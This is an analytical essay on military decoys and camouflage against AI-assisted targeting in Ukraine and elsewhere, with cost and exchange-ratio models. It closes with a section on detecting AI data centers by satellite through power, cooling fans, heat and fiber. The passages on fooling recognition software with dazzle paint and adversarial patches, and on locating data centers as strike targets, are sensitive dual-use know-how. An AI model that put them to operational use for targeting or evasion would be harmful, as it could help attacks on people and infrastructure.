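Both armies in Ukraine now fly drones that choose targets with image-recognition software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that wreckage from a Russian strike on a Zaporizhzhia filling station in July 2026 showed that the drone had picked its own target. A Ukrainian brigade described drones that match a target against a database, lock on and fly to it, with or without a pilot and even under jamming. Such a drone runs all the tests for a decoy in the last seconds of flight, usually with one or two cameras.

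Image-recognition software is fast, and it is accurate on the kinds of images it was trained on. Ukraine's system can detect Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds, according to *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (2026) describes a program small enough to run aboard a satellite weighing a few kilograms. Its developers trained it on 22 categories, which were runways and specific aircraft such as the F-16 and B-52. On new images, it was right more than 95 percent of the time for almost every category.

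None of those 22 categories is a decoy, so the program has no correct label for an inflatable F-16. The score measures how well it tells an F-16 from a B-52. A program that identifies aircraft by shape may well become more likely to accept a good copy as it gets better at recognizing the original.

Performance on military vehicles is less certain. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which draws on a new European collection of military images, calls recognizing them "a considerable challenge," because software trained on civilian pictures may do badly on tanks. Pictures of military vehicles are scarce outside armies. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), researchers testing software on camouflaged vehicles had 24 training photographs for each of 15 types. They found camouflaged examples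 of only seven types, mostly close-ups taken from the ground. Such pictures can show whether a camouflage net makes the software confuse a Leopard with an M1, but not whether a drone would find either tank in a wood.

Armies and their suppliers have far more material. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine. How much this helps against decoys depends on how accurately the footage is labeled. Maurin, the Pokrovsk veteran who now develops decoys, accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known fake. But somebody has to confirm the examples first. If an analyst records a strike on a foam howitzer as a destroyed gun, training on that video teaches the software to identify foam howitzers as real ones.

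Maurin also argues that decoys can tie up an automated system even when it rejects them, since it must still process each one. He calls this a hypothesis. He has watched Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but has not observed the effect on software.

The most detailed public account of decoys beating AI-assisted targeting comes from a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, from late 2025, reports that one side fired a heavy night barrage at the other's artillery and seemed to destroy it. The defending commander had spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of troops and units. By firing on them, the attackers revealed their own positions, and they lost more than half of their fire units. The account comes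 from the winning commander, and his army had reason to publicize the exercise. It does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the officers using it, and drawing fire to locate the enemy's guns would have worked against people without AI too.

The Chinese military also trains crews to tell decoys from real targets. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its drills. Defense One also cites warnings in the army's newspaper that commanders may rely too heavily on such systems and should practice overruling them.

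Newer systems may run more of the tests that a human photo interpreter would. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) reports that Chinese aerospace researchers have presented a group of cooperating AI agents built on large language models, which recognizes objects in satellite pictures and draws conclusions about them. In principle, such a system could notice that a missile battery has no tracks, crew or fuel trucks. There is no public test of one against decoys. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, was already planning for such scrutiny in 2024. He said an inflatable F-35 alone would be worthless because the enemy would discount it immediately, and he wanted decoys that also imitate signatures and pattern of life.

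### Tires, stripes and computed patterns

A defender can also make real targets look unfamiliar, so that the software passes over more of them. In the fall of 2023, satellite images showed tires laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an airbase about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had recently acquired cruise missiles, including the British Storm Shadow, that use an infrared camera in the final stage of flight to compare the scene ahead with stored images of the target. Tires break up a bomber's outline and heat pattern, so the comparison may fail.

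The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* noted that nobody knew whether the tires worked. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tires on a plane's wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reasonably treated this as confirmation of the tires' purpose. But Moore was giving an example in a talk about data and did not claim that any missile had missed. The remark also describes the software of 2024. The bomber silhouettes that Russia painted on the tarmac were presumably meant to cause the opposite mistake, in which a painted shape is identified as a plane.

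In June 2026 Russian trucks began to appear in black-and-white stripes. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* describes white paint over the usual dark green, covering even the wheels. The stripes make a truck in a field easier for a person to notice, but they may confuse a drone's software. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, the lab's director, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, says the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution," meaning they no longer resemble the pictures used to train the software.

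Humphreys expects any one paint pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain its software, and Russia could then change the paint. Russia may already be doing this, since RFE/RL describes a newer truck with swirls instead of stripes. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, told RFE/RL that it keeps adapting too, but gave no details. Moore had described the same cycle with the tires and warned that an army needing six months to retrain would always be behind. Some newer models can recognize an object after training on a handful of pictures of it, or even none, which would shorten the delay considerably if they prove reliable on military vehicles.

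A camouflage pattern can also be an adversarial patch, a printed design that a program adjusts over many trials until a recognition model gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the research center of China's main rocket developer, proposes using such patches for military camouflage. But the designer usually needs access to the enemy's model or a similar one, and a patch tuned against one model may be much less effective against another.

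All of these tricks target a camera and its software, so the attacker can return to the older tests. According to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defense institute RUSI, the stripes' success depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera. The stripes do not hide the engine's heat. A person checking the picture before the strike would also recognize the truck at once, so the paint helps most against drones that strike without a human check.

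## What a decoy is worth: shots, costs and stockpiles

An attacker's error rates on real targets and on decoys give a rough estimate of how many weapons a set of decoys will absorb.

### Shots per kill

An attacker faces R real targets and D decoys. It accepts as real a share p of the real targets and a share q of the decoys, so its strike list holds Rp real targets and Dq decoys. If it cannot tell the entries on the list apart, the share of its shots aimed at real targets is Rp / (Rp + Dq). If each shot has a chance k of destroying the target it is aimed at, the chance that a given shot destroys a real target is kRp / (Rp + Dq), and the average number of shots per real kill is (Rp + Dq) / (kRp).

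Suppose a defender has 20 launchers and 40 decoys, and the attacker identifies 90 percent of the launchers and 60 percent of the decoys as real launchers. The attacker's strike list then has 18 launchers and 24 decoys, so 43 percent of the shots go to launchers. If each shot has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs about 2.9 shots per launcher destroyed, compared with 1.25 if there were no decoys. If better sensors cut the share of decoys mistaken for launchers to 10 percent, only 4 decoys remain on the list and the attacker needs about 1.5 shots per launcher destroyed. These inputs are invented because neither army in Ukraine has published its error rates.

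Missile defense has long used the same calculation with the roles reversed, since the defender fires the interceptors and the attacker sends decoys along with its warheads. Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) counts "apparent warheads" the same way the strike list above counts launchers. *Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys*, an article in *Operations Research*, uses the same inputs to calculate the real targets' chances of survival.

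Wilkening points out that a warhead wrongly classed as a decoy gets through, however many interceptors the defense has left. In the example, two of the 20 launchers are likewise safe unless the attacker shoots at objects it has classed as decoys. He also gives reason to doubt a kill chance of 80 percent. Interceptor designers in the 1990s hoped for about that, but the Patriots of the 1991 Gulf War seem to have managed between 9 and 25 percent, partly because the Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved in flight. When shots miss more often, decoys use up more of them. At a kill chance of 40 percent, the attacker needs 2.5 shots per launcher without decoys and 5.8 with them.

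The attacker can also choose its error rates, within limits. *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Weiner and Rocklin, 1994) models a sensor that scores each object on how real it looks. Real targets score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so the shooter chooses the score above which to fire. The distance between the two averages, divided by the spread within each group, measures how good the sensor is. At a value of about 1.0, a shooter who fires at 90 percent of launchers also fires at 60 percent of decoys. Cutting the decoys to 10 percent while still firing at 90 percent of launchers takes a value of about 2.6.

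A shooter with the poor sensor can still raise its standard for accepting a target. If it accepts only 60 percent of launchers, the model implies that it will accept about 22 percent of decoys. It then passes up eight launchers but wastes far fewer shots, which is worthwhile if it has only 20 missiles.

| Case (20 launchers) | Shots per launcher destroyed | Launchers destroyed by 20 missiles |
|---|---|---|
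| No decoys | 1.25 | 16 |
| 40 decoys, poor sensor, accepts 90% of launchers | 2.9 | 7 |
| 40 decoys, poor sensor, accepts 60% of launchers | 2.2 | 9 |
| 40 decoys, good sensor, accepts 90% of launchers | 1.5 | 13 |

Each additional batch of decoys saves fewer launchers. With the poor sensor and the looser standard, the first 20 decoys save about six launchers from the 20 missiles. The next 20 save fewer than three, and going from 60 decoys to 80 saves one. If each decoy costs $100,000, the first 20 cost about $300,000 per launcher saved and the last 20 about $2 million.

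### The exchange ratio

The exchange ratio is what the attacker spends on striking a decoy divided by what the decoy cost. *From Kalibr to Kinzhal* (Yan, 2025) uses Russian procurement documents to price a Kalibr cruise missile at 168 million rubles, or about $2 million. Against an inflatable decoy costing $10,000 to $100,000, the ratio is between 20 and 200. An Iskander-M ballistic missile, at $2.4 million to $3 million, gives a slightly higher ratio. According to VOA, Inflatech's chief executive told reporters that a defender is "winning economically" if the enemy spends four, or maybe 20, times the decoy's price.

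Both prices in the ratio are uncertain. United24 Media notes that an older export contract with India implies about $6.5 million per Kalibr, which would more than triple the ratio. But Russia replaces its own missiles at the domestic price, so the lower figure is the better one. The decoy's price should include the decoys that nobody shoots at. Metinvest said that about half of its decoys had been hit, which would halve the ratio.

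Cheaper weapons can reverse a decoy's cost advantage. Militarnyi's *Secrets of the "State Defense Order"* gives prices of $2,150 to $2,500 for two types of Russian artillery shell in 2024. A single shell that destroys a $10,000 inflatable costs about a quarter as much as its target, though gunners usually need several. Foam howitzers at a few hundred euros make more sense against artillery.

Even a correct exchange ratio can mislead. If the attacker in the example has 120 missiles instead of 20, it can fire two at each of the 60 objects without trying to tell decoys from launchers. This destroys about 19 of the 20 launchers, compared with all 20 if there were no decoys. The 40 decoys together save less than one launcher, but each absorbs two missiles, so the exchange ratio is twice as high as when the decoys were protecting most of the force.

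Missiles fired at decoys matter only if the attacker had another use for them. When Russia fired at least ten Kalibrs at wooden HIMARS in the summer of 2022, US officials believed its stock of precision missiles was running low. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian servicemen are using HIMARS mockups as decoys for Russian Kalibr cruise missiles* quotes the analyst Rob Lee as saying that a Kalibr fired at a fake in a field cannot hit a Ukrainian city. Ten missiles were worth about $20 million. They were also about 4 percent of the 240 that Yan says Russia had ordered for 2022 to 2024, or six or seven weeks' supply if deliveries were even.

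The same ten missiles would matter less now. NV's *Russia orders 4,000 new missiles* (2025) reports that Russia has ordered nearly 4,000 long-range missiles for delivery between 2024 and 2027, for about $9 billion. Artillery ammunition went through a similar cycle. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russian forces fired most of their reserves in the first two years of the war and then had to ration. In 2025, Russian factories produced about 3.4 million howitzer rounds. If each of Metinvest's 250 foam decoys drew ten of those rounds, they would use up less than 0.1% of that year's output.

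So decoys are worth most when the attacker is short of weapons or time. Even a large air force can run short, and Haun notes that the supply of weapons became a problem in the later campaign against the Islamic State. Atkinson and Kress's *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* gives a simple test for weapons, which multiplies the expected number of threats by the average number of interceptors each one takes and compares the result with the stock. A shooter with a stock well above that number can make mistakes and still have enough, but one below it will run out before the attack ends. An attacker can do the same calculation with its strike list. With 42 objects on the list, 20 missiles are too few and 120 are plenty.

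### Delay, exposure and false kills

Wasted weapons are the easiest benefit to count, but decoys also use up the attacker's time, which may be scarcer. Suppose a drone crew needs ten minutes to examine an object, and launchers stay in place for an hour. The crew can examine six objects before the launchers leave. With no decoys, all six are launchers. With two decoys for every launcher, an average of only two are launchers, so the crew loses two-thirds of its chances to find one, even if it recognizes every decoy and never wastes a missile.

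Gaver and Jacobs (1997), in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, found the same effect in a model of two forces shooting at each other. They had peacekeeping in mind, where soldiers must not shoot civilians, but the equations treat decoys the same way. One side has 100 fighters and 50 decoys. The other has no decoys and has to spread its effort over everything it sees. Each fighter is equally deadly, and the first side to lose 15 percent of its fighters loses the fight. Without decoys, two forces of 100 would reach that point together. Against the decoys, the other side loses with 120 fighters and wins with 130, even though it never fires at a decoy. If it also fails to recognize a fifth of the real fighters, it loses with 130 and needs 140.

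An attacker can win back some of this time by sorting the objects quickly before looking closely. Weiner and Rocklin work through a case with one warhead and ten decoys, in which a precise sensor can examine only three of the eleven objects. When interceptors are few, using a crude sensor first and passing only the doubtful objects to the precise one works far better than using either sensor alone. A decoy that fails the first check takes very little of the attacker's time, which is a reason to spend money on the signatures that the first sensor measures.

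In the model, decoys also expose the attacker, which is under fire the whole time it checks objects. On a real battlefield, the danger depends on the weapon. It can be high for a howitzer crew or a low-flying pilot, but a ship that launches a Kalibr from hundreds of kilometers away risks little, so Ukraine's wooden HIMARS probably exposed the attacker to almost no extra danger.

False kills can help the defender more than the wasted weapons do. Suppose the attacker in the first example knows there are 20 launchers, counts every hit as a launcher destroyed, and stops at 20. It reaches that count after firing about 25 missiles, but only eight or nine of the hits were on launchers. The other eleven or twelve launchers survive, and the attacker has stopped looking for them.

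An attacker that compares its claimed kills with what the defender is known to own should notice when the claims are too high. Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS, and perhaps more Patriots, than Ukraine had received. The two officers who described Ukraine's decoy Patriots for the Modern War Institute write that Russia keeps hunting for the batteries no matter how many its leaders believe they have destroyed. If so, the false kills did not end the search, though they may have given each real battery some days when nobody was looking for it in a particular place. That is probably the most a defender should count on against an enemy who still sees the launchers at work.

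### Crews, sites and cheap drones

Decoys need people to carry, inflate, heat, move and repair them. If an inflatable needs two to four soldiers, setting up 40 at once would take 80 to 160, though one team could set up several in turn. A decoy that has to show a pattern of life needs a crew to stay with it. Soldiers then become the scarce resource, and the exchange ratio does not count them.

The supply of suitable sites also limits the number of decoys. A decoy launcher has to stand where a real one plausibly could, close to a road and within range of a worthwhile target. It also has to be far enough from its neighbors that one warhead does not destroy two objects, especially if one is real. If a district has 50 suitable sites and real launchers occupy 20, at most 30 decoys will fit, and filling every site leaves the real launchers no free site to move to.

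Attackers also learn to recognize decoys. In the formula, a decoy's value rises and falls with the share of decoys the attacker accepts as real. When that share drops from 60 to 10 percent, the 40 decoys absorb no more shots than seven did before. A new design may restore the old rate for a while, but the defender has to pay for it.

A decoy's value changes most when the attacker has a weapon that costs almost nothing. Levitin and Hausken (2011), in *Is it wise to protect false targets?*, show that when decoys are much easier to destroy than the real target, an attacker who cannot tell them apart will often do better by attacking twice. The first attack uses minimal effort to destroy as many decoys as possible, and the second uses all the remaining resources on the targets that survive.

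Small attack drones suit the first attack well. Suppose each costs $1,000, destroys a plywood launcher 80 percent of the time and, for simplicity, never damages a real one. Sixty drones, one for each object, cost $60,000 and leave 20 launchers and about eight decoys. The attacker then fires one missile at each of the 28 remaining objects and destroys 16 launchers. Without the drones, it would have needed 60 missiles to do the same, so at $2 million per missile the drones save about $64 million. The drones might well damage real launchers too, which would make the method more attractive. The defender can build sturdier decoys or shoot down the drones, but both cost money, which weakens the case for decoys because it depends on their being cheap.

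Decoys can also be a poor choice when they take the place of real weapons. In Weiner and Rocklin's example, an attacker's missiles can carry ten warheads, and the attacker can replace any warhead with ten decoys. Against eight perfect interceptors, the attacker does best with ten warheads and no decoys, because at least two warheads are certain to get through. Against more interceptors, it does better to replace some warheads with decoys. A foam howitzer costs so little that nobody gives up a real howitzer to buy it, but the choice is much harder when a decoy costs a large fraction of what the real weapon does.

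### Large targets that cannot move

Most of the benefits above depend on targets that are numerous or mobile. If there are only a few large, fixed sites, the attacker has months to examine each one. It can also photograph the sites after a strike and attack again if it hit a decoy or the real site is still working.

Suppose a defender has five such sites and builds ten decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the real ones. The attacker has 60 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying the site it hits. If it fires four at each of the 15 sites, it destroys 4.7 of the five real ones on average. Without decoys, it would destroy practically all five, so the decoys save about a third of one site. With only 15 missiles, one for each site, it would destroy 2.5 of the five on average, compared with 4.4 if there were no decoys.

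Air defenses can reduce the effect of a large missile stock to that of a small one. If they stop three of every four missiles, the 60 missiles destroy about two of the five real sites, compared with four without decoys. But the decoys need the same protection as the real sites, because placing interceptors only around the real ones would show the attacker which they are. An attacker that keeps its strike small to avoid a wider war is also effectively short of weapons, however many it has.

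Analysts have modeled air bases more than any other fixed target. *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense* (Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes simulations of Chinese missile attacks on Pacific bases that count how many flights the bases can still launch under many combinations of defenses. Strong passive defenses, which include decoys, hardened shelters, dispersal and runway repair, were the most cost-effective way to keep aircraft flying. Beyond a certain level of spending, more defenses of any kind added little. The simulations assume that the attacker has a limited number of missiles. Zeigler and colleagues note that China has greatly expanded its missile production since 2012 and expect the cost of keeping the same number of aircraft flying to rise.

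A defender of a single site has to split its budget between decoys and protection such as concrete. *False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models this choice for a defender with one object to protect, against an attacker who decides how many of the candidates to hit. More decoys make the attacker less likely to aim at the real object, or force it to spread its effort more thinly, but they leave less money to help the object withstand a hit. The model assumes the attacker cannot tell the decoys from the real object at all, which is the most favorable assumption for decoys. That assumption is easier to meet with a plywood launcher seen briefly by a drone than with a building that takes a year or more to put up and has to look busy from then on.

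## What gives an AI data center away: construction, power, heat and fiber

In March 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes with drones that hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. The strikes were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to find out how such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work, and the US military does run some of its computing on Amazon's cloud.

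A month later Iran threatened a site whose location was not public. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the partners. In April an Iranian general released a video that, according to The Next Web (2026), included a map and moved from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. How Iran found the campus is unclear, but a construction site that large near a major air base is hard to keep secret.

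The Emirates now plan to spread the later phases of the project across the country, build some of it underground, and add interceptors and jamming equipment. Reuters's sources did not list decoys among the measures. On November 30, Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had again threatened US-linked data centers in the region.

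An AI data center is a building or campus filled with specialized chips that train or run AI models. The largest known one is Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. These figures are IT power, the electricity for the computers alone. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a September 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site that draws as much power as a city leaves traces that a rival can look for in several places.

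### Cleared land and building shells

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the pictures free. Each pixel is ten meters across, too coarse to show a truck but fine enough to show several hectares of scraped earth. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a watcher can get up to about 145 pictures of one, or fewer where clouds are common.

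Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers used such pictures to find an Amazon data center in Madison County, Mississippi. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in the county, they scanned it for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Knowing the county made the search much easier than it would have been across a whole country.

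Satellite pictures can also contradict a builder's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. The report notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but a rival comparing the pictures with the press release would have believed the pictures.

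The weeks before the roof goes on are especially revealing, because marks on the foundations may show how many rows of computers the builder plans. After that, the roof permanently hides the inside from above.

Until the power and cooling equipment arrives, though, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Both are large, low buildings with flat, pale roofs. A data center has generators and cooling units along its edges, where a warehouse has truck bays. Cleared land is even harder to identify. In May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, the Ajman site was two fenced yards and some storage units near a housing development.

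Documents can clarify what is uncertain from images. American companies need building, water and air quality permits, which local governments usually post online, and the applications can include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Other countries publish less, but a local government announced that it had accepted a completed building at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia.

### Substations, generators and the electricity bill

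A large data center needs a substation, which lowers the voltage of electricity from high-voltage lines. From above, a substation in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and boxes. In China and the Gulf, substations are often indoors, but the cables coming out of them may still be visible. The Federation of American Scientists finds that commercial overhead images with 50-centimeter pixels are good enough to identify most of this equipment.

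Pictures of a substation give a rough idea of how much power it can deliver. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. Pictures later showed a third substation of about the same size, so an analyst could guess that it also supplied about 150 megawatts. That matched the utility's announcement of another 150 megawatts for the site. But the estimate depended on the published capacity of the earlier substation, and a substation near a data center may serve a different customer.

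On-site generators are easier to count. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and large air filters, and usually stand in rows. At Colossus, the county had offered xAI, which built the site, permits for 15 temporary turbines. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Backup diesel generators look like rows of plain, pale boxes without fans. Their combined capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup than that demand would require.

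Some data centers get their power from a plant many kilometers away, so a site without turbines could still be a data center. Colossus 2 draws on turbines across the state line in Mississippi. An underground power line may leave no visible trace.

Electricity records would be more precise than any picture, but getting them means compelling, bribing or hacking the utility. Most buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while a data center's use is high and nearly constant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce limits on AI, points out that cryptocurrency mines have the same flat demand, and the largest American ones have capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Electricity records can therefore identify a large, steady customer without showing that it runs AI, and a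 site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them.

### Counting fans

Cooling equipment is the best evidence of how much power a site uses. AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment to cool them usually sits outside, on the roof or beside the building. There are two common kinds. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few large fans, each several meters across. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes that cool a liquid and blow the heat into the air through many small fans. A commercial picture in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less is sharp enough to count the fans, and costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

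Epoch AI turns the count into an estimate of power. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. The site's total power is estimated as IT power times 1.2 for large cloud companies, or 1.4 for everyone else, unless better information is available.

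A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the fans were measured at 5.5 meters across. From these figures, a model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, the computers in that building could draw roughly 175 to 210 megawatts.

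Few estimates are that close. Depending on how hard the equipment runs, the true capacity could in theory be half or twice the model's figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. So a site that it puts at 100 megawatts has about a one-in-five chance of being below 71 or above 140.

The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The power of Amazon's standard data centers is easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but for now counting fans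 works poorly for Amazon, one of the largest data center builders.

When the evidence is good, researchers can check one estimate against another. For Stargate in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including reported power figures and models based on cooling and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

The fans also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of each building on the campus partly by colored smears over the cooling tower fans, water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside. The smears probably appear because the satellite records different colors a moment apart, so a turning blade is in a different place in each. In March 2026 one building had its towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By August the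 campus had reached 170 megawatts.

The cooling equipment visible from orbit also includes some of the best targets for an attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that destroying some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline.

### Heat from orbit

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts on 10 hectares gives off 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as full sunlight delivers at midday. Fans carry most of this heat away as warm air or water vapor, so the site doesn't glow in a thermal image. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal satellites use, so their sensors mostly record the temperature of solid surfaces.

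Suppose instead that all the heat had to radiate from a roof covering the 10 hectares. A surface at 27 degrees Celsius radiates about 460 watts per square meter. To radiate the data center's heat as well, another 1,000 watts per square meter, the roof would have to reach about 127 degrees. Real roofs stay close to air temperature. If 2 percent of the heat radiated from the roof, the roof would be only about three degrees warmer than neighboring ones. Sunshine creates a much larger difference between dark and white roofs, so a thermal image taken at night is far more useful. Chillers, their exhaust grilles and transformers should be warmer than the roof, but they are small.

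Whether a satellite can pick them out depends on its resolution, and the sharpest thermal satellites are not the ones that look most often.

| Satellite | Width of one thermal pixel | How often it sees a place | Pixels covering 10 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS instruments on US weather satellites | 375 meters | At least twice a day | Less than one |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 meters | Every eight days between them | 10 |
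| HotSat-2 | 3.5 meters | Only when its operator points it there | About 8,000 |

A weather satellite would blend the whole site with the surrounding fields. Landsat could show a warm patch but could not separate the chillers from the roof. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, should be able to. As a single satellite in low orbit, it can probably view a given site only about once a day, and cloud blocks its view. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to show useful detail at data centers, but leaves testing this to future research. Military satellites may well be better, but their owners do not publish performance figures.

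Drones can get much closer, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from them to judge whether a site is operating and what equipment it has. Such flights are simple in Texas but difficult over a country that shoots drones down.

Heat can show that equipment is running, which a count of idle fans cannot. That matters because the average data center in Epoch AI's survey uses only 60 to 80 percent of its capacity. But a hot site could also be a smelter, a bakery or a cryptocurrency mine. Water use is ambiguous too. A 100-megawatt data center that shed all its heat by evaporation would lose about 3,600 tonnes of water a day, which the water company would certainly notice, but a power station could use as much.

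### Fiber

Data centers connect to the outside world through fiber-optic cables, and Epoch AI notes that many new American sites are close to fiber networks as well as major power lines. Crews usually bury the cable in a trench, often beside a road or railway. A trench half a meter wide is far too narrow to see in Sentinel-2 images. A sharper commercial satellite image might show the open trench, or a strip of bare soil for some weeks after it is filled. Once grass has grown over the soil, only access covers and marker posts remain visible.

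An open trench could be for fiber, a water pipe, a gas line or a power cable. Where road authorities publish their permits, these may show the route and the company laying the cable. But fiber also runs to offices, hospitals and phone masts, and network companies often bury more strands than they need, so even an exact strand count would be weak evidence of who the customer is.

Overhead images show at most where a fiber cable runs, not what it carries, because the light stays inside the glass. To learn how much data passes through it, a rival would need the network operator's records or secret access to the cable or the equipment at either end.

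Even that might not identify an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that when thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange huge amounts of data, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network. An outside watcher would see modest, intermittent traffic as data sets and software updates arrive and copies of the model leave. A site that answers users' questions would have steadier traffic, but so would an ordinary cloud data center. Two distant campuses training one model together would be an exception, because they need a very fast link between them. Fiber is probably the least useful signature for finding an AI data center, though it may help to confirm one.

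### What remote detection catches and misses

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies pictures of buildings. In its test, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

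Cooling equipment makes data centers easier to identify above a certain size. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building of only 2,000 square meters stands out. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

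| Power | Equivalent in H100 chips | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very large buildings and industrial plants |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 0.1 megawatts | 100 | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. In a Federation of American Scientists report, a trained imagery analyst doubts that analysts can find even very large sites from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. This conflicts with Koopmanschap and Barten less than it seems to. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 100 are AI data centers, and a program recognizes all 100 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would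 flag about 1,100 buildings, of which only one in eleven would be an AI data center. That list would be useless for targeting missiles, but a government's analysts could examine all 1,100 buildings in a few weeks.

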